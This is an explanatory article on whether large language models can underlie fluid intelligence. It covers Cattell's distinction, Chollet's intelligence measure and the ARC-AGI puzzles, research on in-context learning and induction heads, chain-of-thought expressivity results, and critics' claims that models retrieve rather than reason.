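# Large language models as a foundation for fluid intelligence, and what would have to be added to them

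## What do "fluid intelligence" and "foundation" mean in this question?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from little experience. Its counterpart, crystallized intelligence, is the use of knowledge and skill that someone already has. Psychologists drew the distinction in the 1940s to describe people, and since 2019 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to machines, above all to large language models (LLMs). LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People generally agree that LLMs hold a great deal of knowledge, but disagree about whether they can work out something new and whether engineers who want a machine with that ability should start from an LLM at all. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use both "fluid intelligence" and "foundation"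 in more than one sense.

### Two kinds of ability

The psychologist Raymond Cattell put the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" into print in 1943. He had spent several years trying to build an intelligence test that would not depend on schooling or culture, since the tests then in use mostly rewarded verbal ability and acquired skill. His test had non-verbal problems, which he explained through worked examples instead of spoken instructions.

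In the 1943 paper, which Brown quotes in *Hebb and Cattell* (2016), Cattell described fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between things, whether new or old. It increases until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field. People form these habits through fluid ability, but no longer need insight to use them. A child's score therefore reflects mostly fluid ability, while an adult's best performances come from crystallized ability.

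Brown concludes from letters between Cattell and Donald Hebb that Cattell took over and renamed Hebb's distinction between "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery in Montreal. One of them, R.M., had his right temporal lobe removed at 22. At 30 he scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on non-language tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that anyone who had only talked to R.M. and given him the standard test might have thought his intelligence unimpaired, and the same caution applies to judging a language model by how well it talks.

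A puzzle by John Horn, Cattell's student and later co-author, can be solved by either route. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest go barefoot, and the others wear two shoes. How many shoes do the patients wear? Someone who knows school algebra can let x be the number of one-legged patients, add their x shoes to the 2 × (100 − x)/2 shoes on the others, and get 100. A child who doesn't know algebra can notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the patients average one shoe each. Both methods give 100, so an examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell which ability produced it. Most tests of AI models have the same limitation.

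### Intelligence as a rate

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet later co-founded, summarises his reasoning. Developers with unlimited training data can bring a system to any level of skill, so that skill is weak evidence of the system's own ability to generalise.

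In simplified symbols, his measure is:

I ≈ average over tasks of (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the system reaches on a task. G is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. P is priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning, and E is experience, the new relevant information it took in while learning.

Chollet defines the last three precisely using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. P, E and G are each a share of the shortest program that solves the task. P is the share that the system's starting state supplies, and E is the share that the data supply during learning. G is the share missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Because G depends on the training data and not on the system's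 starting state, the three shares need not add up to 1.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the fraction works. Suppose a child and a heavily drilled program both master the same puzzle, so S is 1 for each. The child has priors of 0.3 from general knowledge and experience of 0.1 from the examples. The difficulty for the child is 0.5, so the child scores 0.5/(0.3 + 0.1), or 1.25. The program has priors of 0.1. Its experience is 0.9, because it has practised on a million puzzles of the same kind. The difficulty for it is only 0.1, because a program that handles all the practice puzzles already comes close to solving this one. It scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1. By this measure, the child is more than twelve times as intelligent as the program, although both are equally skilled at the puzzle.

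In this scheme, Cattell's crystallized ability corresponds to the resulting skill, and fluid ability to the rate at which the solver acquires it. But Chollet's version, unlike Cattell's, counts prior knowledge against the solver. An LLM trained on most of the internet begins nearly every task with a huge P, so even a brilliant answer may earn it little credit.

The formula can't be calculated in practice, because there is no general method for finding the length of a shortest program, so it works as a guide to what a test should control for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sceptical essay with a title similar to Chollet's, mentions never having heard of anyone measuring generalisation and raises the suspicion that maximising it would lead to some trivial case. That seems a fair complaint about the formula. Chollet's practical answer was a test that keeps priors and experience small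 for everyone, so that the plain score is informative. The test depends on that control, and keeping priors small is much harder with an LLM than with a child.

### The ARC puzzle

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize takes to mean the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Chollet described ARC-AGI to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as something like an IQ-test item. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its correct output, then must draw the output for a new input. The made-up puzzle below is smaller and easier than most real ones. In its grids, 0 is black, 5 is grey, 2 is red, 3 is green and 7 is orange.

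```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
input     output       input     output       input     output
2 0 0 0   0 0 0 0      0 0 0 3   0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      ?
0 0 5 0   0 0 2 0      0 5 0 0   0 3 0 0      5 5 0 0
0 0 5 5   0 0 2 2      0 5 0 0   0 3 0 0      0 5 0 0
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0      0 5 0 0   0 3 0 0      0 0 0 7
```

The rule is that the grey shape takes the colour of the single odd cell, and the odd cell disappears. The answer is an orange shape of three cells on a black grid. Another rule, "use the colour in the top row", also fits both demonstrations, but it fails on the test, where the top row is empty. A solver that has only learned to paint things red or green would also fail, because orange does not occur in the demonstrations.

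*PotARCin* (2026) applies Chollet's terms to such a puzzle by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. The priors are what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that things hold together as objects, that they can be counted, and that shapes have symmetries and insides. Puzzles contain no English because languages are culturally acquired, and using one would favour whoever had learned it.

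Real grids can be as large as 30 × 30 cells, with ten colours, and each puzzle usually has three to five demonstrations. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 attempts on the test, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that a solver gets two tries and no partial credit, so a try with one wrong cell fails. The rules they catalogue involve picking out objects, reflecting or moving them, relating their positions, counting, continuing a pattern, or several of these in sequence. People find the original puzzles fairly easy but not trivial. Chollet told Patel that average adults scored about 85%, while Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which paid online workers scored 77% on the public evaluation set.

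Every puzzle has its own rule, which is supposed to make the score meaningful. If rules recurred, a system could store them and look up the right one, which would be crystallized ability. The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the small number of demonstrations also prevents a system from learning the rule statistically from large amounts of data. Chollet never thought these protections were complete. He warned Patel that a developer might train a model on millions of similar puzzles and succeed through overlap between practice and test, like the drilled program in the example above.

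The test now has three generations. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but chains more steps together, and people need about 300 seconds for a puzzle instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two older versions as tests of "passive" fluid intelligence, since the solver receives all the evidence at once and doesn't have to look for it. In a January 2025 remark that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has more than zero fluid intelligence but gives little indication of how much.

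### What a language model is

An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the puzzle above, each digit could be one token. The network is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

The network is trained to predict each next token in existing text. After each prediction, it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in any grammar, arithmetic or geography, but if the fact that Paris is in France helps predict the next word,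 the weights tend to end up encoding it.

After training, the developers freeze the model's weights. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Anything specific to the current task has to be in the context window, the limited number of tokens the network can take in at one time. When an LLM faces an ARC puzzle, its priors are therefore in the weights and the puzzle's demonstrations are in the context. If the model picks up the rule from the demonstrations, researchers call this in-context learning.

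In 2024 Chollet considered frozen weights the main flaw of LLMs, since the model "is not actually learning anything on the fly". Patel suggested that the poor scores of the time might instead reflect how the puzzles were presented, since a person who saw a puzzle as a string of digits would struggle too. Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to write out as sequences, and that LLMs handle them well after some training on closely similar puzzles. On his account, the models could read the puzzles but struggled with the unfamiliar rules.

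A model that has had only next-token training is a base model. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. The training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. This changes the weights, which are then frozen again. With enough of this training, the model learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it is then called a reasoning model.

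### Programs, searches and harnesses

Much of what engineers add to LLMs involves ordinary programs, which are exact instructions that a computer carries out. The rule of the made-up puzzle is easy to write as a program: find the colour that is neither black nor grey, turn every grey cell that colour, and turn the original coloured cell black. Unlike a hunch, a program gives the same result every time, and anyone can check it by running it on the demonstrations.

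A search uses that second advantage by generating candidate programs, running each on the demonstration inputs, and keeping those that reproduce the outputs. The number of candidates grows rapidly with program length. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. Even so, blind search won the 2020 ARC competition against 912 other teams, solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. A search doesn't need a neural network, and Case and Danger built a solver without one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). In 2024, Chollet hoped that a neural network might supply the intuition about which programs to try.

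The harness is the software around a model. It passes observations to the model, stores notes, provides tools and carries out the model's actions. The choice of harness can decide the result. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive games in a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The same model at the same setting scored 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. A claim that "an LLM" did or did not solve the games is therefore unclear unless it specifies which harness was used.

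### Three meanings of "foundation"

On the most ambitious reading, an LLM needs only more data and computing power to develop fluid intelligence, along with everything else. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a critical essay from Notes from the Circus, cites two well-known statements of this idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, so that each tenfold increase gives about the same gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, projected AGI by 2027 by extending straight trend lines. Altman's formula doesn't quite fit this reading, because he counts the resources for running a model as well as for training it, and a reasoning model that thinks for an hour uses a lot of computing power to run. Patel put a purer version to Chollet in 2024, arguing that bigger models acquire the capacity to generalise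 efficiently through next-token training itself. However, in a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, quoted in the forum post *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Another claim is that next-token training yields raw material that further training turns into something else. Patel attributed this view to many supporters of scaling, who expected that adding reinforcement learning or something similar to a scaled-up model would be fairly straightforward. Chollet objected to "straightforward" because he thought the ability to adapt during a task was the entire problem. OpenAI's leadership has since come to think that the addition worked. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested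 people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model.

In the remaining reading, the LLM is one component among several, and the others supply search, exact rules or memory. Chollet argued in 2024 for combining deep learning with program search in this way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has spent nearly a decade advocating "neurosymbolic" systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules.

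Some people reject LLMs as a foundation in any sense. In a March 2026 talk at Y Combinator, Chollet described the work of his new laboratory, Ndea, as rebuilding machine learning on short symbolic models instead of large networks, with no LLM underneath.

GPT-6 Astra has not settled the disagreement between the camps, partly because each can cite it as support. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating because an OpenAI product was building the symbolic world models he had long asked for, though he considered its robustness an open question. Someone on Brockman's side can reply that nobody added a symbolic module, and that a trained network produced the notation while writing notes to itself. Whether Astra is a language model, a language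 model turned into something else, or a hybrid depends on whether something has to come from outside the model to count as a part.

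## Can training on next-token prediction produce the ability to learn new rules?

The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra is partly about what next-token training can produce on its own. In small experiments, networks trained only to predict the next token can work out a new rule from a prompt, which contradicts the common claim that such models can only echo the statistics of their training text. But they do so reliably only when the rule belongs to a family that was useful to learn for predicting the training data, and nobody knows how wide that family is for an LLM trained on most of the internet.

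### Why the loss favours finding the rule

Training lowers the average penalty, or loss, over all the tokens of the training text:

loss = average of −log₂ p(true next token, given the tokens before it)

Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2. (The penalties of 0.7 and 4.6 mentioned earlier use natural logarithms.)

Suppose the training text contains many number sequences of two kinds. In some, each number is double the last, and in others, the differences between neighbours grow by 2. Doubling is four times as common, so a good predictor starts by assigning a probability of 0.8 to doubling and 0.2 to growing differences. If a new sequence begins 2, 4, 8, both rules fit, so these probabilities don't change. The next number is 16 under doubling and 14 under growing differences, which would run 2, 4, 6.

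People make mistakes, so suppose a writer follows the rule 90% of the time, and 1% of the time happens to write the number that the other rule predicts. The probability of 16 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.722, and the probability of 14 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. If 16 appears, the predictor's loss is 0.47 bits. If 14 appears, its loss is 2.41 bits, and the probabilities it assigns to the two rules change a great deal. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's old probability by the probability that rule gave to the number that appeared, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

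| Rule | Belief before | Chance of 14 under the rule | Product | Belief after 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Differences grow by 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.96 |

The predictor now gives 22, the next number under growing differences, a probability of about 0.86. If 22 comes next, its loss is only 0.21 bits, whereas a predictor that kept its old probabilities after seeing the 14 would again lose 2.41 bits. Over many sequences, training therefore pushes the network towards updating its predictions from the context, although nobody has written Bayes' rule into it.

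Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position. Each of these has a floor, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the process and has read everything so far. A model reaches the floor only if its probabilities equal the true ones. When the statistics of a process do not change over time, the floor falls or stays level as the context grows, so a model near the minimum must predict at least as well late in a sequence as early on.

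Riechers and colleagues checked the argument by training small transformers, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, on processes simple enough to calculate the floor exactly. Past flips of a biased coin carry no information about the next one, so the floor stays flat as context grows. In a process that never produces two 1s in a row, one token of context is enough. In a process that always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s, extra context keeps helping, but by exponentially shrinking amounts. The networks' losses converged to the calculated curves. The argument covers only the kinds of context that occur in training. The researchers leave unfamiliar contexts for later work.

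### Compression and Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Loss in bits also measures compression. If a sender and a receiver share a predictor, they can use arithmetic coding to transmit each token in about −log₂ p bits, so the surprising 14 takes about 2.4 bits to send. A predictor with a lower loss makes a shorter file, and the shortest files come from finding the rule that generated the data. Pi is an extreme example. Its digits all occur about equally often, so a compressor that uses only their frequencies needs about 3.3 bits for each digit, but a program of a few lines can print any number of them.

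In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would exploit every regularity of this kind. It works like the example above, but with all possible computer programs in place of the two rules. Each program that reproduces the data so far gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. The probability of a given next token is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that print it next. The predictor's prior includes every computable rule, but no computer can run the predictor, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an output.

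Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that a well-trained LLM comes close to Solomonoff induction. In their theorem, Solomonoff's probability for the next token is about a quarter of the LLM's when the context is long, because the code in the proof uses two extra bits per token. The proof also calculates program lengths from the LLM's own probabilities, so a good part of the agreement comes from the set-up. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position and argues that self-improving AI is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Experiments in which the researchers know every rule in the training data bear on this question more directly than either argument.

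### Choosing among known concepts

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) created a small artificial language. Each of 1,000 training documents followed one of five hidden "concepts", random processes with different probabilities of moving from one token to the next. To predict well inside a document, a network had to infer which concept it followed.

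Xie and colleagues then gave the trained networks prompts made of up to 64 short examples, all from one concept, followed by an example to complete. The training documents did not jump between examples this way, just as a biography never reads "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". They proved that an ideal predictor still identifies the right concept if each example provides more evidence about it than the unnatural joins between examples remove. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it did not rise in a network trained on a single concept or in one trained on random transitions between tokens. The ability therefore came from having to tell concepts apart during training, not from diverse text alone.

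Ordinary text contains few lists of question-and-answer examples, so it is puzzling that LLMs can learn from such lists in a prompt. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes this ability to training passages that repeat a form, such as a list of countries and their capitals. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account of in-context learning from toy settings to practical LLMs.

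The most important result for fluid intelligence in Xie and colleagues' paper is that in-context learning failed when prompts were drawn from five concepts that had not occurred in training. But training on only five concepts does little to teach a network anything beyond how to choose among them.

### Learning a method instead of a list

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, removed that limitation by using a new rule in every training prompt. Each rule was a weighted sum of 20 numbers, with randomly drawn weights. The network was given some inputs with their correct outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers trained it on 32 million sets of weights and tested it on new ones.

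After 40 examples of a new rule, the network's error was below 0.001. Using the closest of the 32 million training rules would have given an error of about 0.2, so memory can't explain the result. A network trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although the closest training rule would then have given an error of 0.5. At every number of examples, the network performed about as well as least squares, the best possible method for this problem. The same training also worked for some harder families of rules, including small decision trees, which the network learned from 100 examples while standard tree-fitting methods could not match it. But Garg and colleagues trained on prompts of this exact form and not on ordinary text, so they showed what a network can learn from prediction when it has to learn new rules to predict its training data well.

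Attention may explain how a transformer can fit a new function while its weights stay frozen. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position in the sequence, a head compares that position with the earlier ones and sums the information from them, weighted by the results of the comparison. A second part of the layer then processes each position separately. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that the weighted sum can perform the same computation as a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network.

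Suppose a prompt gives the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and asks for the output for 3. A conventional learner would use the model y = w × x, start with w = 0, and adjust w by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. The first step sets w to the learning rate times the average of x × y. The average of 1 × 3 and 2 × 6 is 7.5, so with a learning rate of 0.4, w becomes 3 and the prediction is 9. An attention head can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these as weights on the example outputs to get 3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45. Halving that for the average and multiplying by 0.4 gives 9.

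When von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer network of this kind on such problems, its learned weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. To get this exact match, they left out softmax, the step in attention that turns a head's comparisons into positive shares adding up to 1. They expected their finding to explain only a limited part of what happens in a full transformer.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues kept the full design and compared a trained 16-layer network with textbook methods. On data without noise, its predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less well with a single step of gradient descent. Networks of different depths behaved like different methods, and large ones approached the Bayesian ideal. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*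 (2023) also rejects gradient descent as the explanation, in favour of a faster kind of method that uses the curvature of the error. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes deep transformers as refining an inference layer by layer, using a much richer set of algorithms than gradient descent or copying. The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent has therefore not held up well beyond the simplest networks, though the broader finding that prediction training can install a general fitting method has.

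Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close transformers come to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows the family of processes that could have generated the data but not which one generated the current sequence. In one family, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden parts that changed independently, and the table matching symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. A predictor that works out the table needs far less data than one that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated.

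After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the process exactly. A predictor that ignores the pairs loses only 0.124 more, so these networks had not found the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training lost 0.040 more, close to the Bayesian ideal's 0.038. With enough layers and training, a network learned from prediction alone to discover a structure that was new in each sequence.

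### The circuits inside language models

The networks in these studies are tiny and trained on artificial data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the mechanism in models trained on real text. They found attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context and A appears again, these heads raise the probability of B. A head in one layer first records which token came before each token. The induction head, in the next layer, then finds an earlier token that was preceded by the current token and copies it.

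The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so an induction head is a very small rule-learner. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by feeding the model a random string of tokens twice, since knowing English doesn't help predict the repeat. They proposed that a looser form of these heads, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning.

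"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, at the same time as the models became much better at using their context. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The paper also used an unusual measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

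In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested how well 12 models of up to 7 billion weights did tasks after seeing ten examples, which is the kind of ability most people mean by in-context learning. They compared the roles of induction heads and function-vector heads. Function-vector heads produce a compact code for the task itself, such as "give the French word", and inserting this code into a model can make it do the task without examples. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads did.

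Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore wrong about learning from examples in larger models, though induction heads may still be a stage in the development of function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Simple copying still matters for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting made-up token sequences when every induction head was disabled. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that contribute to tasks about abstract relations and whose output resembles function vectors. LLMs thus contain components that represent which rule applies, as well as components that copy.

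### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Each token passes through a transformer's layers once. A wider network can do more work in parallel, but if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the steps have to fit into the available layers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, examined this limit using arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every value fits into one token. With the prime 11, for instance, 21 becomes 10, the remainder after dividing by 11. A model that answers directly must produce 6 immediately after reading "(2 + 5) × 3 − 4 =", while one that writes out its working produces "7 × 3 − 4", then "10 − 4", then "6". Each of these lines needs only one small operation and some copying.

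A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate expressions of every length without intermediate steps, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length. The proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth and gates that can take majority votes, and they can imitate any transformer that has realistic numerical precision and answers directly. NC¹ circuits can grow slowly deeper as the input gets longer, and evaluating these expressions is among the hardest problems they can solve. Almost all complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

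A model with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out its steps. Each token it writes becomes input and passes through the layers again, so the effective depth grows with the number of tokens written. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could handle longer problems than they had seen in training.

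How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer still can't solve problems such as deciding whether a directed graph has a route between two points, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that T steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). With no limit on steps, they can imitate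 any computer.

The proof of this uses the written tokens as memory. Each token records one step of the imitated computer, including how it moved along its memory tape. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves, finds the last time the computer was at that position, and looks up what it wrote there. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer can also get the same power without writing text, by running its layers repeatedly on its own internal state.

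A base model has to produce the first cell of an ARC answer grid without writing any intermediate steps, so any inference about the rule must happen in one pass through the layers. A model that can write down a hypothesis, check it against the demonstrations and try another gets a new pass with each token it writes.

### What a network can express and what training finds

The proofs about written steps show that some setting of the weights can carry out the required computation, but not that training will find it, as Akyürek and colleagues stressed about their own constructions. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the training time needed to learn even an induction head grows with the square of the context length. The loss is also an imperfect guide to what a network has learned. Two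 of Xie and colleagues' networks, with 12 and 16 layers, reached the same loss on new documents but scored 81% and 85% on prompts made of examples.

Feng and colleagues' networks learned to work in steps because every training example showed the steps. Much of the text on the internet gives conclusions without the working, so next-token training on it teaches this skill less well. The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models partly makes up for this. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider it a central challenge for the field to connect the theorems to the behaviour of real trained models.

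### Which objections survive

Next-token predictors can do more than look up stored sequences. Garg and colleagues' error figures show this for small networks, and in LLMs induction heads complete pairs that never occurred in training. Training can also push a model to find the process behind the text, because doing so is often the best way to lower the loss. Fixed depth limits what a model can compute when it must answer immediately, but this matters much less once the model can write out intermediate steps.

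A narrower objection remains, that a predictor can adapt only in ways that were useful in training. Feder and Urbanke tested this by training a network on sequences of paired symbols that all used one fixed table, then shuffling the labels without signaling the change. A person might eventually notice that the old table no longer worked and look for a new one. The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training family cannot, because its prior gives a shuffled table zero probability. In one setting, Feder and Urbanke calculated that this predictor's loss would stay about 2.24 bits per token above the minimum, however long the sequence. The network's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.31 bits per token. However, networks trained with a new table in every sequence learned to work the table out.

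Solomonoff's predictor would eventually have recovered from the shuffle, because a program can describe a shuffled table and its prior includes every program. An LLM falls somewhere between that ideal and Feder and Urbanke's network. Its training text includes computer code, mathematics, puzzles and the rules of many games, so training pushes it to learn a very wide family of rules. The rules of ARC puzzles are new, but they combine familiar operations such as counting, reflecting and recolouring. If an LLM has learned these operations as parts it can recombine, a new puzzle still belongs to the family of rules it has learned. If it has learned only the combinations that people commonly write about, the puzzle lies outside that family, and more demonstrations may help as little as more tokens helped the network with the shuffled labels. The theory allows both possibilities, so deciding between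 them requires tests on new puzzles.

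## Why do critics say that language models retrieve rather than reason?

The best-known critics argue that a language model answers a question by finding something similar in its training data and reusing it, so it should fail when nothing it has stored is close enough. They made this argument before most of the tests on new problems existed, and a series of experiments between 2022 and 2025 seemed to support it. Newer models have since passed harder versions of some of those experiments, and some of the critics' arguments have held up better than others.

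### A store of programs

Chollet made a version of this criticism to Patel in 2024, but he accepted that a model stores more than sentences. He described an LLM as an "interpolative memory", a huge curve fitted to its training data that gives sensible values at points between the data. In his account, much of what the curve encodes is small procedures for solving familiar kinds of problem.

Patel offered a question from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. A class has 30 students, of whom a fifth are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. In Chollet's view, a model recognises the type of problem, puts the new numbers into a stored template and runs it. He accepted that this could be called reasoning in a weak sense. Reasoning in the stronger sense means assembling a new program from smaller pieces when no stored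 one fits, and he thought LLMs had very little of that ability.

Chollet argued that more training data would not help, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. As he put it, "Generality is not specificity scaled up." Besides the low ARC scores, his favourite evidence was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. LLMs could decode shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed on a shift of nine, which suggests they had not learned the general procedure, since it works for any shift.

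Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template in its training data. But if a template can be as abstract as "learn a language from its grammar book", almost any success can be explained by one, and the theory no longer predicts which tasks a model will fail.

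Chollet conceded that language models generalise to some degree. A model has limited room, he said, so it has to compress by storing reusable pieces and expressing new programs in terms of them. But he insisted that a model, as a smooth curve, could only generalise locally. The small transformers of Garg and colleagues are also smooth curves, yet they fitted rules that were not in their training data. This counts against the claim that such a network can only retrieve, but it does not show how far beyond its training a large model can generalise.

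Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to tasks that were new relative to its training data. He thought we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI if an LLM reached 80% on ARC without training that anticipated the test. He revised his view once models learned to reason before answering. His 2024 argument is best read as a claim about models that answer straight away, and experiments at the time gave it a good deal of support.

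### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

One way to tell a general skill from a stored routine is to test the same skill under a changed convention. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. There, 27 + 35 is 63, because seven plus five makes one nine, which carries, and three left over.

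GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, got 98.2% of such sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9, even when told to think step by step. It mostly understood what base 9 meant, since it correctly named the next number in that base 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74%), which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Familiarity with the base therefore mattered more than closeness to base 10.

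Other tasks showed the same gap. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. It correctly worked out the results of Python programs 73.5% of the time, but 24.8% of the time in an invented version of Python that differs only in counting list positions from 1 instead of 0.

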